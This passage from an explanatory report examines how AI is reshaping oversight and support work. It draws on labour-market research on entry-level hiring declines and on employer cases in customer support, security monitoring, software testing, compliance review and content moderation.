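Changes over time also fit the theory. A rise of one standard deviation in the expertise an occupation requires predicts an 18 percent rise in pay. A rise of a tenth of a standard deviation over a decade predicts a 5 percent fall in employment, if the number of tasks stays the same. Separately, a 10 percent increase in the number of tasks predicts 14 percent more employment and about 3 percent higher pay.

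### One oversight job, two predictions

A security analyst dismisses false alarms, investigates suspicious alerts, and carries out the response, such as resetting passwords and informing the people affected. AI could take over the false alarms and leave the investigation to the analyst, or it could investigate and recommend a response for the analyst to carry out. The rule's predictions for analysts' pay and employment, relative to other occupations, are opposite in these two cases.

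| | AI takes the simple alerts | AI takes the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Work left for people | Difficult investigations | Following instructions, contacting users |
| Training needed | More | Less |
| Pay | Rises | Falls |
| Number of analysts | Falls | Rises |

These predictions assume the amount of work stays the same, but in both versions AI also removes tasks. Suppose a team of ten spends half its time on false alarms. Once AI handles those, five people can do the remaining work, unless the number of investigations doubles.

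If AI takes over diagnosis, the loss of tasks works against the rise in employment. By Autor and Thompson's estimates, a 10 percent loss of tasks would cancel the extra employment from a fall in required expertise of about 0.28 standard deviations, which is about a fifth of the gap between a proofreader and an electrician on their scale. Required expertise would therefore have to fall substantially just to keep employment level. Past averages may not apply to AI, but they suggest that growth in the number of analysts is far from certain.

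The number of analysts could be a misleading measure of oversight. If AI handles the simple alerts, the remaining analysts can still diagnose problems, but beginners no longer get the cases they used to start with. An organisation that uses AI for diagnosis might employ more analysts than before and still have hardly anyone who can tell when the AI is wrong.

AI could also take over simple alerts first and diagnosis a few years later. Analysts' pay would then rise before it fell, so a pay rise today would not mean that the job was safe.

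### What would contradict the rule

A fair test of the rule would compare oversight occupations that had lost similar amounts of work, because losing many tasks can reduce both pay and employment in an occupation without refuting the rule. It would count against the rule if pay fell where AI had taken over simple alerts and rose where it had taken over diagnosis, or if employers demanded more training after AI had taken over the hard tasks. Researchers would also have to decide which tasks were hard before looking at pay, or they could explain any result by relabelling the tasks afterwards.

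Autor and Thompson identify four outliers that fit the model badly: telephone operators, office machine operators, textile machine operators, and operators of lathes and similar machines. Employment in all four collapsed, and they are almost certain that a combination of automation and foreign trade was the cause. The model assumes that every occupation has some simple tasks that machines cannot do, but these occupations did not have enough of them. All four consisted of operating machines, which is uncomfortably close to some oversight work.

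The four outlier occupations matter most in the strictest test. The researchers calculated how each occupation's expertise would have changed if it had lost all the routine tasks it had in 1977. The calculated change predicted later pay well with or without the outliers, but it predicted later employment only when the researchers excluded them. The rule is therefore a better guide to oversight workers' future pay than to their future numbers.

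The employment prediction also depends on two assumptions. The first is that demand grows strongly when a service becomes cheaper. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks may have fallen simply because businesses needed only so much bookkeeping. The second is that the remaining tasks stay in the same occupation. This assumption failed for flight engineers, because airlines gave their remaining tasks to the pilots. If companies give an analyst's remaining tasks to software engineers or managers, the analyst's job could disappear even though people still do the hardest part of it.

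## Is AI cutting entry-level jobs, mid-level jobs or both?

The evidence so far shows entry-level jobs shrinking and mid-level jobs holding up. In a large sample of American firms, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI has fallen since late 2022 among workers in their early twenties and grown among those in their late thirties and forties. Few economists deny that employment has fallen among young workers, but there is disagreement about how large the decline is across the whole economy and how much of it AI caused.

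### Young workers in the payroll records

The best-known evidence comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American firms that together employ more than 26 million people. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed a fixed set of these firms, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers, every month from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by ratings of how much of their work a language model could do, and compared employment in June 2026 with employment in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

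The sample showed no sign of widespread job losses when workers of all ages were counted together. Total employment rose by about 6 percent, and employment in the group of occupations most exposed to AI rose by about 4 percent.

Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. The study's headline figure combines these changes: young workers' employment in the two most exposed groups is 19 percent lower than it would be if it had grown at the same rate as in the other three. This shortfall was 15 percent in July 2025.

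About half of the shortfall thus comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, so the shortfall is not the share of young people who lost their jobs. It may also exaggerate the harm. If a graduate who would have become a programmer takes a less exposed job instead, the exposed occupations lose a worker and the comparison group gains one. The total number of 22- to 25-year-olds in the sample fell by only about 2 percent, although every older age group grew.

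The researchers also compared the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, using data from firms with records going back to 2018. The table shows the difference in employment growth between the two groups, in percentage points. A negative number means the most exposed occupations had lower employment growth. The second and third columns of figures adjust for other differences between occupations, starting with the share of workers who have a degree.

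| Age | No adjustment | Adjusted for education | Adjusted for education, interest rates and remote work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −17.9 | −9.1 | −8.0 |
| 26–30 | −4.8 | −4.5 | −4.4 |
| 31–34 | −1.4 | −1.5 | −3.1 |
| 35–40 | +0.1 | +1.3 | +1.4 |
| 41–49 | +3.1 | 0.0 | +0.8 |
| 50 and over | −0.9 | −2.9 | −2.9 |

Before any adjustment, only the youngest group has a statistically significant gap. With all three adjustments, even that gap could be due to chance.

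MindLounge's *Where did the first rung go?* (2026) explains that a pause in hiring shrinks the youngest group of workers more than the others. The group aged 22 to 25 covers only four years of recruits. If firms that recruit at 22 hire nobody for a year and dismiss nobody, the group shrinks by a quarter, because its oldest members turn 26 and nobody replaces them. Older groups hardly change. A pause in hiring would have this effect whatever its cause.

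Brynjolfsson and colleagues also acknowledge that a general slowdown in hiring affects workers in exposed jobs more, because these jobs are more likely to require a degree and so more of their workers start at 22 or later. But they found a similar divergence in jobs that do not require a degree, and among workers aged 18 to 21. Starting ages differ less in these groups, so they cannot easily explain the whole gap.

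### Fewer hires, and perhaps less need for book learning

The number of young workers fell because firms hired fewer of them. Since 2022, American workers of all ages have become less likely to start a new job or leave one. The departure rate for young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI fell at least as much as for those in the least exposed occupations, so dismissals cannot explain the employment gap between the two groups. Their hiring rates, however, diverged after 2022.

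Pay has changed much less than employment. Among new recruits in their early twenties, starting pay shows no clear relationship with AI exposure. In Autor and Thompson's theory, losing easy tasks and losing hard ones have opposite effects on pay, and the researchers suggest that these effects may be cancelling each other out. Employers may also be slow to adjust salaries. The records cover only base pay, so they would not show a change in bonuses or shares.

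How people use AI also seems to matter. Anthropic publishes an index that classifies conversations with Claude by whether the user hands over a task or works on it with the model. Brynjolfsson and colleagues matched these conversations to occupations. In occupations where handing over tasks was one standard deviation more common, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew about 10 percentage points less. The difference was under 4 points for workers aged 26 to 30 and under 1 point for those over 40. Among workers over 40, employment grew slightly faster in occupations with more collaborative use.

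To explain the age difference, the researchers distinguish tacit knowledge from codified knowledge, which people can learn from textbooks and written procedures. They measured an occupation's codified knowledge mainly by the education it requires, and its tacit knowledge mainly by the required work experience and on-the-job training. Employment of young workers grew more slowly in occupations with more codified knowledge, while employment of experienced workers grew faster in occupations with more tacit knowledge.

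The evidence on tacit knowledge is stronger than the evidence on codified knowledge, because only the link with tacit knowledge remains after adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation. Neither result shows that AI was the cause. But if the explanation is right, employers now value experience more and offer fewer of the jobs in which people used to gain it.

### Firms that adopted AI

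A high exposure rating does not mean that employers use AI, so Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, looked for firms that had adopted the technology. They combined job advertisements with the LinkedIn résumés of about 65 million workers at more than 280,000 American firms. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its operations. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had done so. These made up less than 4 percent of the firms but about 16 percent of employment.

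From 2015 to 2022, junior employment followed parallel paths at adopters and other firms. It then fell at the adopters relative to the other firms, by about 9 percent after six quarters. Senior employment had been growing faster at the adopters since 2015, and still did. The researchers also compared juniors with seniors at the same firm in the same quarter, which removes anything that affected the whole firm equally, and again found a fall of about 9 percent.

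The advertisements may help explain this. After 2023, tasks that AI can do became rarer in adopters' advertisements for junior jobs, with no similar change for senior jobs. Hiring of juniors slowed sharply, fewer juniors left, and slightly more were promoted.

The decline began within months of ChatGPT's release, when few firms could have automated much. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that employers stopped recruiting for jobs they expected AI to take over soon, although they cannot test this directly. They add that the decline could be temporary if those employers expected too much of AI. AI models have improved a great deal since 2023, so such a reversal now looks less likely.

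The main weakness of this comparison is that firms chose whether to adopt AI. The adopters are much larger than the other firms, and a company that recruits AI specialists may be reorganising in other ways too. An error in the opposite direction is also likely, because the study counts firms that use AI without ever advertising for a specialist as non-adopters. This would make the effect look smaller than it is.

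### Britain and continental Europe

British evidence resembles the American results. The economist Bouke Klein Teeselink found that British firms highly exposed to AI had reduced employment, mostly in junior positions, according to *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026).

Danish evidence fits the age pattern but not the usual explanation that AI use caused it. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in eleven occupations exposed to AI and linked their answers to government registers. Chatbots had no noticeable effect on earnings or hours up to the end of 2024, according to MindLounge. They later found that young Danes had also lost ground in exposed occupations, but that the changes at individual firms were unrelated to whether the firm encouraged its staff to use AI, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026).

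This seriously weakens the case that AI caused the decline in Denmark. However, employers may cut recruitment because of what they expect AI to do, whether or not they encourage chatbot use today. The Danish evidence on pay and hours also predates the AI agents that can now finish long tasks by themselves.

In the euro area, the business cycle seems to explain most of the recent weakness in youth employment. In *Youth employment amidst cooling labour demand*, a study for the European Central Bank, Chaloupka and Dias Da Silva (2026) compared youth employment with economic growth. They concluded that the weakness was broadly normal, since young workers always suffer more in a slowdown and firms had hired unusually many of them after the pandemic. Information and communication technology was an exception. According to MindLounge's account of the study, youth employment in that sector fell by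 18.6 percent in three years, more than the cycle alone would imply.

### Did AI cause the decline?

Interest rates are the most obvious rival explanation. Two Google economists, Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet, pointed out that job advertisements in occupations exposed to AI began to fall in spring 2022, about half a year before ChatGPT. The US central bank had just started raising rates, and firms in technology, finance and consulting were cutting back after a hiring boom. MindLounge reports that these three sectors employ about 38 percent of workers in the most exposed occupations and less than 2 percent of those in the least exposed.

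Brynjolfsson and colleagues replied by testing how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates. Occupations exposed to AI were less sensitive than average, because the most sensitive jobs include construction work. Adjusting for sensitivity left the gap for young workers almost unchanged, at 17.8 points instead of 17.9. Excluding technology firms or computer occupations also made little difference, and the gap kept widening long after rates peaked. However, the measure of sensitivity uses data from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may understate how much the 2022 rate increases affected office work.

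*You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026) provides a separate estimate, using US Census Bureau data that link employers to their workers. In the fifth of industries most exposed to AI, counted state by state, employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12 percent in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because hiring dropped. Tucker calculated that changes in interest rates could explain up to a quarter of the relative decline.

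Remote work is a stronger rival explanation, because it affects much the same occupations as AI. Beginners need supervision and learn from the people around them, so they may be worth less to an employer whose staff work from home. Lambert and Schindler cite research which found that engineers who sat near their colleagues received 18.3 percent more feedback, and that younger and newer staff benefited most.

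The two economists examined 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. When they considered AI and remote work separately, a difference of two standard deviations in an occupation's exposure to either one predicted a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of hires. When they included both, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often undetectable. Firms that advertised remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 also later hired relatively fewer juniors than firms with a similar mix of occupations.

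Brynjolfsson and colleagues got a different answer from the payroll records. Adjusting for remote work reduced their gap only from 17.9 to 15.2 points. Young workers also lost ground in exposed jobs that people can rarely do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. When the researchers copied Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could, AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of hires. They suspect the results differ because Lambert and Schindler used data from online profiles and advertisements. The two teams also defined "junior" differently, one by job seniority and the other by age. Nobody has yet settled which result is more reliable.

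The two explanations may also be connected. The economist David Deming argues in Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* that the pandemic split junior office jobs into separate digital tasks, which AI could then take over. Lambert and Schindler limit their claim to the relative hiring of juniors and seniors up to 2025, and they do not rule out a large effect of AI.

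Adjusting for education weakens the Canaries result more than any other adjustment. It halves the gap for young workers in the main sample. In a second sample of firms, with records from 2021, it cuts the gap from 19.3 points to 5.9, which is too small to distinguish from chance. Something other than AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, may have hurt job prospects for graduates in general.

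The researchers answer that AI may have its effect through education. If AI is best at what colleges teach, adjusting for education removes part of the effect they want to measure. They therefore treat 18 points and 9 points as the ends of a range. The argument is reasonable, but they can hardly test it with these data, because graduates make up no more than 35 percent of any occupation in the least exposed fifth. Better evidence for their view comes from occupations with few graduates, where exposed young workers also fell behind.

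Some of the decline also began too early for AI to have caused it. Youth employment in the most exposed occupations rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed ones between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, and has since fallen about 30. The first 13 points of that fall only reversed the pandemic boom. Brynjolfsson and colleagues emphasise the other 17, which came after November 2022. By then the exposed occupations had already returned to their 2018–2019 relative position, so a reversal of the boom alone should not have caused a further fall.

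Their own earlier results suggest that AI's influence began later. In a February 2026 update, the decline became statistically significant only in 2024 with their broadest set of controls. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, where the three researchers work, concludes that other factors probably drove the declines before then. This is somewhat at odds with Hosseini and Lichtinger's finding that junior employment at adopting firms began to fall at the start of 2023.

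National survey data also cast doubt on the size of the effect. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations for young workers was 13.2 points in the ADP payroll sample but only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and the smaller figure could be due to chance. Results from the two sources are very similar for professional, information and financial services, where both show a gap above 20 points. They differ most for education, health and public administration, where exposed occupations did slightly worse in the payroll records but much better in the survey.

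The researchers attribute part of the difference to a 2024 change in how the Census Bureau weights the survey's answers. Without weights, the survey's gap roughly doubles, but only to 4.7 points. The researchers acknowledge that the size of the effect may be specific to their sample, and that some young people may have found work at firms outside it. The ADP clients in the study are larger than the average American firm and include no newly founded companies.

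Other national data support the direction of the result but not its size. *Young Workers' Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, a Federal Reserve analysis, found a link between AI exposure and falling employment only among younger workers. In that analysis, the main reason was that fewer people were moving straight into a job from outside the workforce, as many students do when they graduate. Yet the Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* (2026) shows job growth in the occupations that young graduates tend to fill. Yale's Budget Lab has found little relationship between AI exposure and total employment.

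AI has probably reduced the hiring of beginners in some office occupations, above all in technology, finance and professional services, and more since 2024 than before, but how much is still uncertain. The cause matters less for the supply of future overseers than for economic policy, because a graduate whom no bank hired in 2024 gained no experience in banking, whether the reason was AI, interest rates or remote work. Remote work could do extra damage, because the beginners who do find jobs may learn more slowly. But the cause affects what happens next. Hiring that fell because of interest rates can recover when rates fall, and Lambert and Schindler think better management could solve the problems of training people remotely.

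### Signs of trouble further up the ladder

Mid-level workers have fared better than entry-level workers. In the ADP sample, employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI grew by about 10 percent between November 2022 and June 2026. July 2026 figures for software developers on the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's public dashboard show large declines in employment at ages 22 to 25, modest declines in the next-youngest groups and growth among older workers. Customer service representatives follow a similar pattern, with declines up to age 30.

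The damage may be starting to reach people in the first years of mid-level work. The lab finds faint signs of the same divergence among workers up to age 34. In the sample of firms with records from 2021, workers aged 26 to 30 in the most exposed occupations fell 7.4 points behind, though the gap is no longer statistically significant after adjusting for education. Many people of that age are past the entry stage, especially in software.

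A gap at these ages could reflect an earlier drop in entry-level hiring rather than a loss of mid-level jobs. People who weren't hired at 24 in 2023 were 27 in 2026, so the drop is now reaching the next age group. Hosseini and Lichtinger avoid this problem by using each job's seniority instead of the worker's age. But they divide jobs only into junior and senior, so growth in top jobs could hide losses in mid-level ones.

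Experience also seems to protect some workers less than others. In occupations where fewer than 30 percent of workers have a degree, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that exposed workers up to age 30 had fallen behind. An earlier version of the study, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), put the age limit at 40. The researchers have since changed how they match workers to occupations, so 30 is probably the better figure. Both figures are a reason for concern about oversight jobs that people can enter without a degree.

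Weaker demand for mid-level workers may show up in their pay before their numbers fall. Lambert and Schindler describe a study by José Azar and colleagues in which starting pay at exposed firms fell by 5.9 percent for mid-level positions, almost as much as the 6.3 percent fall for junior ones. In the payroll records, people of all ages who stayed with the same employer received smaller raises if their jobs were more exposed, but the differences were small. Together, the two sources suggest only that any pressure on pay is not limited to beginners.

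Layoffs would be a clearer sign, but there is little evidence of them so far. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a study of California unemployment insurance claims that found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among college-educated workers in jobs exposed to AI. Claimants generally need a recent work history, so few of them can have been first-time job seekers.

None of these studies reports separate results for middle managers, and company announcements are a poor substitute. When Amazon cut about 14,000 corporate jobs in October 2025, it said it wanted fewer layers of management. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, then said the reason was the company's culture, not AI, at least for now. Firms removed layers of management long before they had AI, so cuts like these show little about AI's effects.

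A fall in employment among workers aged 35 to 40 in jobs exposed to AI would be much stronger evidence that AI was reducing mid-level jobs. The oldest people who missed out on entry-level jobs in 2023 will turn 35 in 2033, so a fall in that age group before then could not just be a delayed effect of those earlier losses.

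## Which analyst, support and troubleshooting work is AI taking over?

AI has taken over the most work in content moderation and customer support, where it now handles a large share of simple cases on its own. It also does parts of security monitoring, software testing and financial review, but there is less evidence that this has eliminated jobs. People generally still handle cases that are unusual or disputed, or where mistakes would have serious consequences.

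The table shows official US forecasts for occupations that involve this work. The figures for the shrinking occupations come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupations with the largest job declines*. Content moderators are missing because official statistics have no separate category for them.

| Occupation | Jobs, 2025 | Projected change by 2035 | Percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service representatives | 2,666,000 | −141,800 | −5.3% |
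| Computer user support specialists (help desk) | 750,600 | −26,200 | −3.5% |
| Network and computer systems administrators | 323,600 | −13,200 | −4.1% |
| Information security analysts | 192,900 | +40,600 | +21% |
| Software quality assurance analysts and testers | 187,600 | +10,600 | +6% |
| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | 1,532,400 | −85,600 | −5.6% |
| Claims adjusters, examiners and investigators | 376,100 | −20,600 | −5.5% |

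### Customer and IT support

A support worker finds out what is wrong, looks up the customer's account or device, tries the likely fixes in order and records the result. If nothing works, the case goes to a more experienced colleague. AI chatbots can now do all of this for common problems, such as a forgotten password or a late parcel. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, point out that chatbots can also sort cases by topic and difficulty and leave the harder ones to people. At IBM, an AI agent answers 94 percent of employees' questions to the human resources department, according to *The Work AI Handed Back* (Illingworth, 2026).

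People still handle cases in which a customer is upset or the instructions don't cover the problem. Management professor Brooks Holtom says chatbots often have to refer complaints to a worker (Bussewitz, 2026, *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants*). The worker can judge how serious the complaint is and find a creative solution within the company's rules.

Customer service employment fell by 130,180 jobs, or 4.8 percent, in the year to May 2025, according to official data in the Daily Herald. The Bureau expects the occupation to lose only slightly more than that in the decade to 2035. The survey behind the one-year figure pools three years of responses, so it measures any single year imprecisely, but the ten-year forecast still seems to understate the likely losses. In the payroll records, the losses are among younger workers.

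Help desk employment has held up better. The official count of computer user support specialists rose from 729,500 in 2024 to 750,600 in 2025, although the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects it to fall from now on. These workers also train people to use equipment and do physical work that a chatbot cannot, such as setting up, repairing and replacing it. But the Bureau expected the number of network support specialists, who maintain an organisation's networks, to grow by 2 percent between 2024 and 2034.

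Some employers give the AI to support workers instead of customers. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a review by the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, describes a study of a large call centre that gave its agents an AI assistant. Productivity rose 15 percent overall. Novices and less skilled agents resolved 30 percent more issues per hour, while the most skilled agents got no faster and their answers got slightly worse.

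If agents become 15 percent more productive, a call centre needs 13 percent fewer of them to handle the same number of calls. But the AI assistant makes difficult work easier for beginners, so by Autor and Thompson's reasoning it could bring more people into the job and hold down their pay.

### A tiered support desk before and after AI

Many support desks are divided into tiers. The first tier is mostly beginners, who take every case, solve the simple ones and pass the rest up with notes on what they have tried. The second tier is experienced staff, many of whom started in the first.

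Suppose a desk receives 1,000 cases a day. The first tier solves 700 and passes the other 300 to the second tier. Each first-tier worker handles 20 cases a day, including those passed up, and each second-tier worker handles 10. The desk then introduces an AI system that solves 600 of the 700 simple cases. The effect on the first tier depends on where the remaining 400 cases go.

| | Before AI | AI passes all 400 to the first tier | AI sends hard cases straight to the second tier |
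|---|---|---|---|
| Cases reaching the first tier | 1,000 | 400 | 100 |
| First-tier staff | 50 | 20 | 5 |
| Cases each beginner solves per day | 14 | 5 | 20 |
| Hard cases each beginner sees per day | 6 | 15 | 0 |
| Cases reaching the second tier | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Second-tier staff | 30 | 30 | 30 |

If all 400 cases go to the first tier, the share of a beginner's cases that are too hard for them to solve rises from 30 percent to 75 percent. Seeing more hard cases could be good training if someone has time to explain the answers. Without that help, beginners mainly pass cases to a higher tier.

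If the AI can recognise hard cases and send them straight to the second tier, the five remaining beginners solve more cases than they used to but never see a hard one. The second tier still needs 30 people. If three of those 30 leave each year, the desk would have to replace them by promoting three of its five beginners, where it once had 50 to choose from, or by recruiting from other companies.

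The example leaves out several things that would raise staffing. Hard cases take longer, some customers will come back because the AI's answer was wrong, and people may ask for help more often if they get it instantly. But if all 400 cases go to the first tier, the desk would need 2,500 cases a day to employ 50 first-tier workers again.

Someone should also check the AI. If reviewers read one in 20 of the 600 daily conversations, they read 30 a day, which is work for one and a half people at the same pace. The desk has then cut at least 30 first-tier jobs and created one or two, which probably don't suit a beginner.

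### Security monitoring

When a security alert arrives, an analyst looks up the machine and user involved, compares the activity with what is normal for them, and either dismisses the alert or investigates. If the analyst finds a real attack, they contain it, for example by disconnecting a computer, and then write a report. Microsoft and Google, among others, sell AI agents that collect background information on alerts and close obvious false alarms. Companies often still require a person to approve drastic steps, such as cutting off a server that customers depend on.

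Most public evidence about these tools comes from the companies that sell them, so it is hard to know what share of alerts AI now resolves. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number of security analysts to grow because attacks are becoming more frequent and the spread of AI has increased the need for security. Besides sorting alerts, analysts also search for weaknesses, set security standards and test disaster recovery plans.

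However, the Bureau has lowered its ten-year growth projection to 21 percent. A year earlier, it was 29 percent, according to O*NET OnLine's *New York Employment Trends*. The Bureau does not attribute the decrease to AI.

A bigger concern is where future security analysts will come from. The Bureau says many analysts previously worked in IT departments, often as network and computer systems administrators, and support specialists also move into security. It expects both occupations to shrink while the number of security analysts grows by a fifth. There may still be enough candidates, because those occupations are much larger, but fewer will have spent years sorting out ordinary faults if AI does that too.

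### Software testing, code review and incident response

Software testers plan what to test, run the tests by hand or with a program, judge the results and report defects to the developers. Code reviewers read a colleague's proposed change and check whether it works as intended and whether it could break anything else. When a service fails, on-call engineers search its logs and recent changes for the cause, undo or repair the faulty part, and check that the service has recovered.

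AI can write code and tests, comment on proposed changes, and search logs for a likely cause. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (Rohde, 2026) says Anthropic has reported that AI wrote about 90 percent of the code for its programming tool, Claude Code. Rohde argues that people still have to verify such code because a change can pass its own tests but break something elsewhere, such as compatibility with an older version.

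Rohde's evidence includes a 2025 trial by the research organisation METR, in which experienced developers took 19 percent longer with AI tools on large projects they knew well. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions. AI has improved so much since then that the slowdown is no longer a useful estimate of its effect. The developers also complained that the models lacked unwritten knowledge about the project. That problem may last longer, since a model cannot look up information that nobody has recorded.

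SIEPR reports that employment in coding-heavy occupations is still growing, though more slowly than before, and that online job advertisements for software developers grew faster over the past year than those for other occupations.

Testers have done worse than developers. Official figures show a 7 percent fall in the number of testers, from 201,700 in 2024, according to O*NET OnLine's *National Employment Trends*, to 187,600 in 2025, although some of this could be a revision to the data. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers* projects 198,200 testers in 2035, still fewer than in 2024, and a 10 percent increase in developers.

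Testers' pay and job outlook fit poorly with the theory that cheap execution makes evaluation scarce and valuable. Testers specialise in evaluation, yet they earn a median of $104,300 a year, compared with $135,980 for developers, and the Bureau expects their number to grow more slowly. One possible reason is that much of testing follows scripts that programs could already run before modern AI. Another is that developers who write less code themselves have more time to test it, so evaluation becomes a larger part of their job and leaves less work for specialist testers.

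Incident response is harder to assess because official statistics count the people who do it as developers or administrators. There is also little independent evidence on how often AI finds the right cause of a real failure.

### Financial and compliance review

Bookkeeping clerks record transactions, match them against bank statements and look into differences. Claims examiners check whether an insurance policy covers a loss, read the documents, decide how much to pay and refer suspicious claims to an investigator. AI can read the documents, match the records and draft a decision, leaving people to handle mismatches, disputes and suspected fraud.

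Bussewitz reports that companies often have poor documentation of how they do their bookkeeping and data processing, so they cannot easily hand the work over to AI. Even so, the Bureau expects about 106,000 fewer clerks and claims staff by 2035. It expects the number of accountants and auditors, who usually have a degree and take on the more complex work, to grow.

Compliance reviewers check a product or transaction against laws and company rules before it goes ahead. At Meta, employees used to assess the risks of new features, including risks to young users and the spread of falsehoods, and had to approve each feature before its release. Fortune (2025) reported that AI would now evaluate these risks itself.

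Meta planned to automate up to 90 percent of its risk assessments, according to Particle.news' *Meta to automate 90% of risk assessments and launch AI ad tools*. Human experts would still review novel or complex cases, and products in the European Union would keep more manual oversight because of EU rules for online platforms. Zvika Krieger, a former director of responsible innovation at Meta, said some automation could help, but the quality of review would suffer if the company automated too much.

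The plan relies on someone noticing that a case is novel. An experienced reviewer might see an unfamiliar risk in a feature that looks ordinary, but the feature may never reach that reviewer if AI assesses it first and misses the risk. The same problem arises wherever AI decides which cases people see.

### Content moderation

Content moderators check posts flagged by users or software against the platform's rules and decide whether to remove them, restrict them or leave them up. They also handle appeals. Large platforms have for years used software to remove obvious spam, but language models can now apply written rules to posts that must be judged in context.

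AI did half of Meta's content review by June 2026, according to Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026). Meta aimed to raise that share above 90 percent for some types of content by the end of the year, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*.

According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), people still write the rules, train the AI systems and measure their performance. They also make the final decision when someone appeals against losing an account, and report cases to the police when the law requires it. Meta says that in early tests its AI found more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as human reviewers did, and made over 60 percent fewer mistakes.

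Some Meta employees told the Guardian that the company's AI moderation systems often miss nuance, especially in languages other than English, and that users find it harder to get a wrong decision corrected (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Meta replied that in its latest tests the AI made 13 percent fewer mistakes than people and found 10 percent more violations. Both accounts could be true, because the AI could make fewer mistakes on average but more in less common languages or unusual cases.

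The job losses are clearer here than in the other work. *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) quotes a Guardian report in which one Meta employee described "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their staff. Meta also announced in March that it would rely less on outside moderators from companies such as Accenture (Bloomberg, *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI*, 2026).

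TikTok, which must publish its numbers under European law, had 6,354 human moderators for the European Union in October 2024 and 3,738 in the first half of 2026, according to Shopifreaks' *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (2026). That is a fall of 41 percent, although the 2026 figure was 64 higher than in the previous half-year. In the first half of 2026, TikTok removed about 104 million uploads, 94.1 percent of them without human review. That leaves about 6 million removals that were not fully automatic, plus appeals and posts that moderators decided to leave up.

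AI does not account for all of the cuts. *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (Israel, 2026) reports that TikTok and Meta dismissed hundreds of people in Ireland and Spain while moving part of the work elsewhere. But TikTok has also cut staff in Asia, including in Singapore, Malaysia and Indonesia, according to The Straits Times' *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year* (2026), so the work has not simply moved from expensive countries to cheaper ones.

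### Employers that changed course

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, relied heavily on an AI chatbot for customer service, then began recruiting human agents again in 2025. Bussewitz reports that its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, acknowledged the company had gone too far in using AI to cut costs.

In June 2026 Ford said it had hired or promoted 350 veteran engineers after its AI tools for quality control performed worse than expected. Illingworth reports that Charles Poon, the vice president in charge of vehicle hardware engineering, said Ford had mistakenly thought that giving AI its design requirements would produce a high-quality product. Ford has kept the AI and credits its improved quality to the tools and the engineers together.

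Nobody knows how common such reversals are, since companies have little reason to advertise them. The market research firm Forrester says 55 percent of employers regret cutting jobs for AI. It expects companies to quietly reverse half of those cuts by hiring workers abroad or at lower pay, according to *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced* (Stan, 2026). Regret expressed in a survey is weak evidence that employers are restoring jobs, and refilling a job abroad does little for the person who lost it.

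Ford's decision shows that an employer can recover lost expertise while the experts are still available, but not that it can train new ones. The 350 engineers learned their trade before Ford automated the checks, and a company that returns to human checks in 2045 may find far fewer people like them.

IBM is a better example of investment in beginners. It plans to triple its entry-level hiring even though its AI agent answers nearly all routine HR questions. If it does, it will show that an employer can automate simple work and still want juniors, although they will need some way to learn other than answering those questions.

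### Jobs removed, changed and created

Announced layoffs are a poor measure of the jobs AI has removed. SIEPR notes that some companies blame AI for cuts made to reverse overhiring during the pandemic or to free up money to invest in AI. In US Census Bureau data, only 5 percent of firms report that AI has affected their employment, and as many report gains as losses.

According to SIEPR, human resources executives say AI's effects are more visible in jobs that companies merge or never fill. Rohde reports that Salesforce, for example, has said AI reduced some of its hiring needs in engineering and customer service.

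Many more jobs have changed than disappeared. A help-desk technician gets fewer password problems, a call-centre agent reads suggested answers, and a developer spends more time reviewing code than writing it. Each may keep the same job title, so official statistics would show no change even if the job now required much more or much less skill.

The new jobs mostly involve supervising AI. Holtom suggests that retail workers whose employers want them back could audit a chatbot's conversations with customers and recommend improvements, perhaps for higher pay. Meta says it will strengthen its team of experts on its content rules. AI auditing is another new job.

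There are no official counts of people who supervise AI agents, but companies have good reason to keep the number small. A Reuters investigation quoted in The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* described an internal Meta plan to cut many teams by 60 percent and leave small, "talent-dense" groups to oversee virtual workers. Reuters reported that the plan collapsed, but it shows that at least one large employer wanted small teams to do this supervision.

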